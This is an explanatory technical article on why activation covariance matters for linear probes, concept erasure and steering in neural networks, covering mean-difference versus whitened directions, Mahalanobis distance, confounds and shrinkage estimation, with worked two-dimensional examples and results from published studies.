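# Why covariance matters when probing, steering and erasing concepts in neural networks

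## Activations, class means and covariance

A probe reads a concept, such as truth or deception, from a neural network's internal state. Erasure removes the concept from that state, and steering pushes the network towards or away from it. All three require locating the concept first. The simplest way is to average the network's internal states over examples with the concept, average them again over examples without it, and subtract one average from the other. This ignores how the states scatter around their averages, which their covariance measures, and that matters for some purposes but not others.

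### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds to. The vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. To represent a whole text with a single vector, people use the activation at the last token or the average over tokens.

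An activation is a point in a high-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example: the further an activation lies along the furriness direction, the more strongly the model represents the input as furry. The idea comes partly from older work on word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man".

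*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Some transformers place the days of the week on a circle, and some place the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. The weak version is so hard to refute that Lee and colleagues doubt it should be called a hypothesis. The choice of concept also matters. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. In practice, one has to check for each model, layer and dataset whether a direction is enough to represent the concept.

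### Probes, erasure, steering and AUROC

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish between using a concept direction for measurement and using it for intervention. Measurement uses a probe, which is a small classifier, here usually linear, trained to detect the concept in activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by the matching entry of a weight vector w and adds up the results to get a score, wᵀh. A high score means the concept is probably present.

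Erasure changes the activations so that a probe can no longer detect the concept, ideally while changing as little else as possible. The standard method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Steering changes the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, most simply by adding a multiple of the concept direction.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) probed, erased and steered the concept of truth. Their probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly when tested on the kind of statement they were trained on. After the team erased one kind of truth with LEACE, new probes for that kind did no better than chance. Steering a smaller Llama model along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by only 0.05 on average.

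Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold, so it measures only how well the probe ranks examples. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. For example, one probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was trained on pre-written true and false statements that followed a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person, and it scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

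### Class means and two covariances

Suppose the concept is harmfulness. One collects harmful and harmless prompts, runs the model on each, and records an activation h per prompt. Write μ₁ for the average activation of the harmful class and μ₀ for that of the harmless class. The mean-difference direction is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The vector between the two class means is also called the difference-in-means or mass-mean direction. Karlekar and colleagues rescale it to length one, which doesn't change its direction. The main alternative is logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best classify the training examples, without computing any means.

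The variance of a quantity is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix Σ of the activations h has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. For any weight vector w, the scores wᵀh have variance wᵀΣw, so Σ gives the spread of the activations in every direction, not just along individual coordinates.

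With two classes there are two covariances to keep apart. The within-class covariance measures deviations of each activation from the mean of its own class, and averages the result over the classes:

Σ = ½(Σ₀ + Σ₁).

The total covariance, Σ_tot, measures deviations from the overall mean, as if nobody had labelled the data. It is larger, because the gap between the classes counts as spread too. For two classes of equal size the relation is exact:

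Σ_tot = Σ + ¼δδᵀ,

where δδᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢδⱼ. The proof is short. With balanced classes the overall mean lies halfway between μ₀ and μ₁, so each activation's deviation from it is the deviation from its own class mean plus or minus ½δ. Multiply that out and average. The cross terms vanish, since deviations from a class mean average to zero, and what remains is Σ plus (½δ)(½δ)ᵀ. If a fraction π of the examples is positive, as Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) note in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, the ¼ becomes π(1 − π). With one positive in ten it is 0.09, and the total covariance is then much closer to the within-class one.

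### A two-dimensional example

Real activations have too many dimensions to picture, so take a network with two. The classes are balanced and Gaussian, with means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and they share one within-class covariance. Then:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean difference δ | (2, 0) |
| Within-class covariance Σ | [[2, 2], [2, 4]] |
| Inverse Σ⁻¹ | [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]] |
| Total covariance Σ_tot | [[3, 2], [2, 4]] |

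Adding the concept to an input changes only the first coordinate on average, shifting the activation two units to the right. But the two coordinates vary together within each class, with a correlation of about 0.71. Each class forms a tilted oval cloud, about 2.6 times as long as it is wide, whose long axis rises to the right at 58 degrees. The second cloud is a copy of the first shifted two units to the right, and the two overlap heavily. The total covariance differs from the within-class covariance only in the variance of the first coordinate, because the second component of δ is zero.

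AUROC is easy to calculate here. Take a random positive and a random negative example and subtract their scores. The difference has mean wᵀδ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so, as Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte set out,

AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), with SNR = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The formula needs the scores to be Gaussian within each class, which is a much weaker demand than Gaussian activations, and on real models it is roughly true: about three quarters of the score distributions they examined had little skew. A probe that reads only the first coordinate has a signal of 2 and a noise of √2, so its AUROC is Φ(1), or 0.84. A probe that reads only the second coordinate has no signal and gets 0.5.

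### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that turns the tilted ovals into round clouds, with variance one in every direction and no correlations. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, define it as multiplication by a matrix W that satisfies

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Whitening rotates the cloud until its long and short axes line up with the coordinate axes, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This removes the correlation of 0.71, whereas standardising each coordinate separately, as is common, equalises the variances but leaves the correlation unchanged.

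Rotating a round cloud leaves it round, so there are infinitely many whitening matrices. The choice W = Σ^(−1/2) ends by rotating the cloud back to its original orientation, and Kessy and colleagues prove that it moves the data less, in mean squared distance, than any other whitening matrix. In the example, it sends δ from (2, 0) to about (1.90, −0.63), so the gap between the classes now has a second component, although the concept originally affected only the first coordinate.

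Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance after whitening. In the original coordinates, the distance of an activation h from a mean μ is

√((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)).

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In two or more dimensions, it also depends on the direction of the step. In the example, a step of (2, 2) from a class mean runs roughly along the oval and has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41. A step of (2, −2) runs across the oval and has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.16, so it reaches a point far more unusual for the class, although both steps have the same ordinary length of 2.83. The Mahalanobis distance between the two class means is 2, which happens to equal their ordinary distance.

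Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that ordinary lengths and angles in a network's hidden space depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix D, and undoing this in the next layer's weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. When Cain did this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits, its predictions stayed the same, but cosine similarities between activations shifted by 0.13 on average and about 28% of nearest neighbours changed. One reason to prefer Mahalanobis distance is that it stays the same too, because δ becomes Dδ, Σ becomes DΣDᵀ, and D cancels out of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

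The argument only partly applies to transformers. Their normalisation layers rescale activations by Euclidean length, so the next layer cannot compensate for an arbitrary D, and the original coordinates are still somewhat special. Whitened coordinates are arbitrary in another way, because they depend on the dataset used to estimate Σ.

### How uneven real activations are

If activations spread evenly in all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, whitening would only rescale, and nobody would need to bother with covariance. They are nowhere near even. A common measure is the participation ratio, which Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, uses to count effective dimensions:

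PR = (Σᵢλᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ²,

where Σᵢ means a sum over i and the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes of the cloud. Equal variances give the full number of dimensions, and a cloud stretched along a single line gives 1. The two-dimensional example has 1.29. In the 768-dimensional models that Oskin trained, the ratio fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last.

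The larger Llama model is even more lopsided in relative terms. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying et al.) puts the effective dimensionality of its data below 100 in an 8,192-dimensional layer. Its appendix gives "less than 200", but both estimates are small fractions of the layer's dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what a single layer adds to the residual stream of a Llama model clusters in about 500–800 of 4,096 dimensions. This is a milder concentration, but it is not directly comparable because it describes only one layer's contribution.

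There is no settled account of why activations vary more in some directions than in others. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, review several candidate explanations, including word frequency, the training objective and the attention mechanism. In their experiments, they found that training updates fall disproportionately along a few directions in which the activations already vary, which would tend to increase the unevenness. They also cite work that treats the unevenness as a useful form of compression, so it need not be a defect.

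When Ying and colleagues plotted true and false statements along the directions of highest variance, the two kinds were thoroughly mixed. They separated along directions with lower variance, so most of the variance comes from things other than truth. A mean difference that points even slightly towards a high-variance direction will pick up a lot of that unrelated variation when used as a probe.

Σ is much harder to estimate than δ. For an 8,192-dimensional layer, δ has 8,192 entries and Σ has about 33.6 million distinct ones, while labelled examples of deception often number in the hundreds. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte measured Mahalanobis distances of 88 to 478 between the true and false classes in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 2 in the example above. Taken at face value, these distances mean that the classes do not overlap at all, though they are probably partly an artefact of estimation,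 since one of the datasets had 371 examples and only half of them were used for the estimate. Using a badly estimated Σ can be worse than using none, and some tasks may not need Σ at all.

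## The direction a concept moves activations and the direction that best detects it

Adding a concept to an input moves the average activation by δ. Measuring how far an activation lies along δ can detect the concept, but another direction usually works better, because a good detector also has to cancel out whatever else makes activations vary. Neuroscientists ran into this problem before AI researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) contrasts a surgeon, who needs to know where in the brain a function sits, with an engineer building a brain-computer interface, who only needs to decode the patient's mental state accurately. Researchers were training classifiers that suited the engineer, then interpreting the weights as if they showed where the function sits.

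### Pattern and filter

Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second sensor picks up none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) the filter, meaning the weights that extract the signal. They call (1, 0) the pattern, meaning how strongly the signal appears in each sensor.

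The pattern and the filter can both be defined by least-squares regression. The pattern is the vector of coefficients for predicting the activation from the label, and the filter is the vector of coefficients for predicting the label from the activation. For a yes-or-no label, the coefficient for each coordinate of the activation is the gap between that coordinate's two class averages, so the pattern is δ. The filter points along the whitened direction, Σ⁻¹δ.

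To see why, recall that a probe with weights w has the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw).

Substitute u = Σ^(1/2)w. The ratio becomes

SNR = uᵀ(Σ^(−1/2)δ) / ‖u‖,

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when u points the same way as Σ^(−1/2)δ. Changing back to w gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ,

where ∝ means "proportional to". The maximum is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the Mahalanobis distance between the class means. In whitened coordinates the noise is equally large in every direction, so the best probe simply points from one class mean to the other. Σ⁻¹δ is that same probe in the original coordinates. Statisticians have known it since the 1930s as linear discriminant analysis.

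In the two-dimensional example, δ = (2, 0) and the filter Σ⁻¹δ = (2, −1) are 26.6 degrees apart. The filter gives the second coordinate a negative weight even though its average is the same in both classes. The two coordinates tend to rise together within each class, so a high second coordinate suggests that the first is high for reasons unrelated to the concept. The negative weight subtracts some of this shared variation. Both probes have a signal of 4, but the noise is √8, or 2.83, for δ and only 2 for the filter. Since AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), the AUROC is 0.84 for δ and 0.92 for the filter.

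The filter's advantage depends on the correlation staying the same. Suppose new data has the same class means and the same variances, but a different correlation between the coordinates:

| Correlation in the new data | AUROC of δ | AUROC of the old filter |
|---|---|---|
| +0.71, as in training | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| −0.71 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The old filter beats the mean difference δ only while the correlation stays above 0.35. If the correlation turns negative, the subtraction adds noise. Changes in the correlation don't affect the mean difference, because it uses only the first coordinate, but its AUROC would fall if that coordinate's variance doubled.

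The filter can change a lot even when the concept's direction stays the same. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) show this in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* with a signal along (1, 0) and a distractor, their word for irrelevant variation, along (1, 1). The best weights for detecting the signal are (1, −1), at right angles to the distractor. If the distractor rotates, the weights have to rotate with it. If the signal's direction changes instead, rescaling the weights is enough. They conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. They also tested each neuron in VGG16, an image classifier, and found that a direction learned from data captured more of the information in the neuron's input than the neuron's own weight vector did.

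### Converting one into the other

A change of units also affects the pattern and the filter in opposite ways. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves that multiplying one coordinate by some factor multiplies that entry of the pattern by the factor and divides that entry of an unregularised logistic-regression filter by it. The angle between the two therefore depends on the coordinates, a problem Cain raised about angles in general. In whitened coordinates, the 26.6-degree angle becomes zero. It makes more sense to treat δ as a displacement and Σ⁻¹δ as a rule for measuring activations than to treat them as two estimates of the same direction.

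Haufe and colleagues give a formula for turning a filter into a pattern. For a single score wᵀh,

pattern = Σ_tot w / variance of the score,

which is the covariance of each coordinate with the score, rescaled. In the example, Σ_tot(2, −1) = (4, 0), which points along δ again.

The conversion recovers the concept's pattern only if the probe extracts the concept well. Applying it to the mean-difference probe w = (2, 0) gives (6, 4), even though the concept does not appear in the second coordinate. The second entry is nonzero because the probe's score still contains noise shared by both coordinates. Haufe and colleagues warn about this problem and advise checking how accurately a probe decodes the concept before interpreting its pattern.

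They tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. Logistic-regression filters correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without regularisation, and at 0.65 or 0.76 with it. After conversion, the correlations rose to 0.96–0.99. The covariance between each sensor and the label did equally well. For a yes-or-no label, that covariance is proportional to δ, so anyone who has the labels can estimate the pattern without training a classifier.

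Real brain recordings showed the same result. For each of five rhythms in the electrical activity of a resting person's brain, a single source in the brain reproduced the pattern with a correlation of at least 0.96, but no single source reproduced the filter with a correlation above 0.56.

### When logistic regression finds the filter

Most people who train a linear probe use logistic regression and never compute Σ. Whether they end up with Σ⁻¹δ depends on the data. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds that an activation h belongs to the positive class are

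δᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant.

Both class densities contain the same term in hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which cancels in their ratio, leaving log-odds that are linear in h. Logistic regression fits linear log-odds, so its weights converge to Σ⁻¹δ as the amount of data grows. If the class covariances differ, the quadratic terms don't cancel, and the fitted weights generally point in a different direction.

The need for ample data is a bigger problem in practice. When a layer has thousands of dimensions and there are only hundreds of examples, some hyperplane will almost always separate the training classes perfectly. Unregularised logistic regression then converges to the hyperplane with the widest margin, which depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary. Practitioners usually penalise large weights to avoid this. With balanced classes, a very heavy penalty turns the weight vector towards δ. A published logistic-regression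 direction may therefore be close to the filter, the pattern, or neither.

### Marks and Tegmark's test on language models

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this question in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". To find where the models represent truth, they ran a model on a false statement about Chicago and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a matching true statement about Toronto. One group of positions where this shifted the answer towards "true" was the statement's last word and full stop, and they trained their probes on activations from there.

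*The Geometry of Truth* defines two "mass-mean" probes using δ, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. One scores an activation h by δᵀh, and the other, the whitened probe, by δᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the within-class covariance. The paper uses the whitened probe only on held-out statements from the training dataset, where the covariance should be the same, and the plain probe on every other dataset. This fits the flipped-correlation example, but it also means the transfer results don't show how well the whitened probe would have transferred.

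In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, mean-difference probes transferred to new datasets about as accurately as logistic regression, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer either method. In the 7-billion-parameter model, mean-difference probes transferred less accurately.

Marks and Tegmark then used the probe directions to change the models' answers. They showed the model two Spanish–English translations already labelled true or false, followed by a third for it to label. While it processed the third, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They measured the result by D, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the normalised indirect effect is

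(D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Zero means that the change did nothing. One means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. The formula for true statements mirrors this one. In the table, the first number in each pair is the effect of turning false into true and the second that of turning true into false:

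| Probe's training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .13 / .19 | .77 / .90 | .55 / .99 | .58 / .89 |
| Cities and their negations | .33 / .52 | .85 / .97 | .61 / 1.00 | .81 / .95 |
| "x is larger than y" | .28 / .27 | .71 / .79 | .61 / .96 | .67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | .07 / .13 | .26 / .53 | .54 / 1.02 | .66 / 1.03 |
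| Likely and unlikely text | .05 / .08 | .70 / .54 | .18 / .46 | .68 / .27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, two probes trained on the same statements about cities, with similar accuracy on the translations, had effects of .13 and .77. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of probe have nearly equal effects, and logistic regression is slightly better at turning true into false for both sets of city statements. The distinction between patterns and filters doesn't explain why the larger model is so much less sensitive to the choice of probe.

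Part of the gap may come from how they scaled the vectors. They chose each vector's length so that adding it raised the average false statement's score on the corresponding probe to that of the average true statement. For the mean-difference probe, that vector is δ itself. For a filter, it is the projection of δ onto the filter, which is (1.6, −0.8) in the two-dimensional example. If the model's later layers detected truth with the same weights as the logistic-regression probe, both vectors would have had the same effect, to a linear approximation. The 13-billion-parameter model's later layers evidently use other weights. The projection is also shorter than δ, and much shorter if the angle between δ and the filter is wide. The logistic-regression vector was therefore a smaller step, and a longer one in the same direction might have had a larger effect.

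The "likely" dataset in the last row of the table contains no factual claims, only snippets of text that end in either a probable or an improbable word. Probes trained on it classified truth poorly overall, and on some datasets worse than chance. The dataset's mean difference still turned false into true with an effect of .70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, close to the .77 from true and false statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations are also probable. Truth and probability had a correlation of .95 in their test set. A large causal effect on these translations is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth rather than plausibility.

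### Evidence from vision models

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can add a concept to a picture without changing anything else. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and changed the parts of cartoon birds. They ran the network on each picture with and without the concept to get the concept's true direction for that picture. They then compared δ with the weights of a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate classes by the widest margin.

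As the theory predicted, δ was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, while the classifier's weights better separated pictures with the concept from those without it. The first result is not very surprising, because the average of many with-and-without differences is itself a difference of means, so the test is biased towards δ.

Their experiment on correcting models is more informative. The timestamps appeared only on pictures of melanoma, so the network learned to treat them as a sign of cancer. Pahde and colleagues retrained it with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp direction, then measured how much of its decision still came from the timestamp's pixels. In VGG16, that share was 62% before correction, 54–60% after correction with four kinds of classifier weights, and 26% after correction with δ. For sticking plasters, which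 appear in some of the original photographs, the corresponding shares were 51%, 43–50% and 31%.

δ did not always do better. On the brightened X-rays, correcting another network, ResNet-18, with logistic regression gave 74% accuracy when every test image carried the artefact, compared with 67% using δ. Removing the timestamp shortcut from ResNet-18 with δ also cut its accuracy on clean photographs from 84% to 76%, a larger loss than with any of the classifiers. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

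Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn two directions for each concept in an image classifier. The decoding direction locates the concept in the picture. Moving the activation along the encoding direction tests whether the classifier's prediction depends on the concept. They need both directions to map how much each part of a picture contributes to a prediction through a given concept.

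### Between the filter and the pattern

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, treat pattern and filter as two points on a single scale. For a direction v of length one, let R² be the squared correlation between the score vᵀh and the label, and V the variance of the score. They look for the v that maximises

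R² · V^γ.

When γ = 0, only predictive accuracy counts, and v is the filter. When γ = 1, v is δ. As γ grows, v turns towards the direction in which activations vary most, regardless of the label. In the two-dimensional example, the filter has the higher squared correlation (0.50 against 0.33), while δ has the higher variance (3 against 1.6). The product of squared correlation and variance is 0.8 for the filter and 1 for δ.

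Fel and colleagues tested the scale on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. In their training set, every bird's background matched its type, so a classifier could succeed by ignoring the bird. They penalised reliance on the background along directions with different values of γ and scored the results by the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The filter did worst, at about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, below even a logistic-regression probe. Accuracy rose quickly with γ and levelled off between 1 and 2, so δ was on the plateau. The nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than with δ.

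The two-dimensional example shows why penalising the filter can fail. If a classifier's weights are (1, 2), they are at right angles to the filter (2, −1), so the penalty would be zero. But adding the concept, a step of (2, 0), changes the classifier's output by 2. The output stays the same only if the weights are at right angles to δ. The 61% may exaggerate the problem, because estimation error affects a filter far more than δ. Fel and colleagues estimated these directions from a validation set of 512 images in a space of 384 dimensions.

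### When other things differ between the classes

All of this assumes that δ is the shift that would result from changing the concept and nothing else. Fel and colleagues state that, in the data used to estimate the direction, the concept has to vary independently of everything else that affects the activations. They met this condition by showing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. Datasets of honest and deceptive text rarely contain such closely matched pairs.

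Write a for the concept's own shift and b for the shift caused by a confound, such as the template the examples are written in. If the confound is more common among positives by a fraction g, then

δ = a + g·b and Σ⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹a + g·Σ⁻¹b.

The confound affects both directions. Whitening reduces its influence only to the extent that the confound also varies within each class, because only that variation appears in Σ as noise.

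In the two-dimensional example, let a = (2, 0) as before, and suppose that template A raises the second coordinate by 4 compared with template B. The table shows what happens when the training examples use the templates in different proportions. The AUROCs are for new data written in a single template, where only the concept can help:

| Positives / negatives in template A | δ | Filter, up to scale | AUROC of δ | AUROC of filter |
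|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | (2, 0) | (4, −1) | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 75% / 25% | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 100% / 0% | (2, 4) | (0, 1) | 0.61 | 0.50 |

With partial confounding, whitening helps a lot, though the filter still scores below the achievable 0.92. With complete confounding, whitening makes detection worse because the template is constant within each class and so contributes nothing to Σ. The filter then uses only the second coordinate, so it detects the template and does no better than chance on the concept. Held-out data with the same confounding would not reveal the problem, because both probes score 0.92 on it.

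No choice of covariance solves this problem. Haufe and colleagues note that none of the linear methods they consider can separate two brain processes that occur together, and that analysis alone can't show whether the processes are linked naturally or by the experiment's design. They also warn that a large artefact can dominate δ even if it is only slightly correlated with the label, because its covariance with the label grows with its size.

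The remedy is to collect better data. Marks and Tegmark sampled the wrong countries for their false statements about cities in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so that statements ending in "China", for example, were not mostly true. They also added negated statements. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated with or without "not" in the sentence, so close association accompanies truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones, and much of it should cancel out of δ. Adding the negations raised the mean difference's effect on false statements from .77 to .85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from .58 to .81 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The same idea failed for numbers. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made probes more accurate on the translations, but it cut the mean difference's effect from .71 to .26 in the 13-billion-parameter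 model. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it.

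## Choosing and estimating the covariance matrix

Computing δ takes two averages, and whitening it also takes a covariance matrix. The researcher has to choose which vectors to compute the matrix from, then estimate it, usually from too few examples.

### Which covariance

For a probe, the obvious choice is the within-class covariance Σ, because it measures the variation that gets in the way of telling the classes apart. The total covariance leads to the same direction. Write w = Σ⁻¹δ. With balanced classes,

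Σ_tot w = Σw + ¼δ(δᵀw) = (1 + ¼δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ,

and therefore

Σ_tot⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹δ / (1 + ¼δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The denominator only rescales the vector. In the two-dimensional example it is 2, so the total covariance gives (1, −0.5) where the within-class covariance gave (2, −1). With unbalanced classes, only the ¼ changes. Using the total covariance helps when labels are scarce, because one can estimate δ from the labelled examples and Σ_tot from a much larger unlabelled set of the same kind. However, the choice of covariance affects distances, and in the example the Mahalanobis distance between the class means falls from 2 to 1.41 with the total covariance.

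A third option is to compute the covariance from general text, such as a sample of web pages. General text is plentiful, so the estimate is good, but this covariance may differ from the one needed to separate the two classes. If the two coordinates in the example had the opposite correlation in general text, whitening with that covariance would do worse than plain δ, just as the old filter did when the correlation flipped. General-text covariance makes more sense for describing what is normal for the model than for separating two classes.

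Estimating the covariance requires subtracting the mean activation first, whatever the data. Cain defines whitening with the average of hhᵀ, which equals the covariance only if the activations average to zero. Language-model activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone away from the origin, so without centring, the direction with the largest apparent variance may just be the direction of the mean.

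### The causal inner product

The fourth candidate doesn't use activations at all. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from a language model's last step, where it compares the final activation λ with a vector γ for each token in its vocabulary:

P(token) ∝ exp(λᵀγ).

Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore can't determine a unique way to measure angles between concepts. This applies Cain's point about hidden layers to the output.

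To choose one anyway, Park and colleagues require concepts that can vary freely of each other to be at right angles. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept is uninformative about the other. These conditions rule out most inner products but leave one free positive number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for setting these numbers, so they set them all to 1, which gives the causal inner product

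⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the vocabulary vectors. Estimation is easy: LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 tokens, and anyone with the weights can read off their vectors.

The causal inner product is meant for comparing concepts and for converting a direction that measures a concept in the output into one that changes it, through multiplication by Cov(γ)⁻¹. The inner product does not directly help find the probe that best separates two sets of activations, because Cov(γ) contains no information about how those activations vary.

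*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to check whether concepts are separable, and treats values near zero as approximate separability. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. This is a serious problem for the evidence because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.016, so unrelated vectors would also be expected to give values near zero.

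In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) compared ordinary geometry with this whitened one. They computed the difference in activations for each pair of contrasting prompts, scaled each difference to length one and added them up. One version used ordinary length, and the other used length after multiplication by Cov(γ)^(1/2). For truthfulness and utility in LLaMA-2 chat models, both versions gave nearly the same direction as the plain mean difference, especially from the middle layers on.

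This is weaker evidence against whitening than it sounds. Nguyen and Leng never compared δ with Σ⁻¹δ, because the whitening changes how much each pair counts in the sum and then cancels out of the direction. They also found that the vocabulary vectors vary by similar amounts in most directions. Whitening therefore has little to correct in those vectors, but activations vary far more unevenly.

### Too few examples

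The deviations from a class mean add up to zero, so each class loses one independent deviation. With n examples in two classes, the estimated within-class covariance Σ therefore has rank at most n − 2. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) gives the general limit, n − L for L classes. Five hundred examples in an 8,192-dimensional layer cover at most 498 dimensions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 7,694 others, so the estimated Σ has no inverse.

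Having more examples than dimensions makes Σ invertible but not accurate. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the principal axes of the estimated cloud, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Then

Σ⁻¹δ = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀδ / λᵢ) vᵢ,

where Σᵢ again means a sum. An axis with an estimated variance of 0.01 gets ten times the weight that it would get at 0.1. Sampling error makes the smallest variances look too small, because the estimation picks out whichever directions happened to vary least in the sample. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the estimates run from about 0.09 to 2.9. The inverse then gives the quietest axis nearly twelve times the weight it should have.

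For Gaussian data, if δ is known exactly and Σ is estimated from n examples in d dimensions, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the estimated filter is on average about 1 − d/n times the best possible. In the two-dimensional example, the best squared ratio is 4, compared with 2 for plain δ. If the best filter had the same twofold advantage in a layer with 8,192 dimensions, the estimated filter would need about 16,400 examples to match plain δ, and would do worse with fewer.

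### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is to mix the estimate with something simpler:

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + α·m·I,

where I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance across coordinates and α runs from 0 to 1. No variance can then fall below αm, so the inverse exists and no axis gets an enormous weight. In the example m = 3, and 50% shrinkage gives

½[[2, 2], [2, 4]] + ½[[3, 0], [0, 3]] = [[2.5, 1], [1, 3.5]].

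Its inverse turns δ into a multiple of (2, −0.57). With full shrinkage the matrix is 3I and the direction is δ itself. The path between them looks like this, with the last column showing what happens if the correlation changes sign in new data:

| Shrinkage α | Direction | AUROC, same correlation | AUROC, correlation flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (2, −1) | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 25% | (2, −0.80) | 0.92 | 0.75 |
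| 50% | (2, −0.57) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 75% | (2, −0.31) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 100% | (2, 0) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

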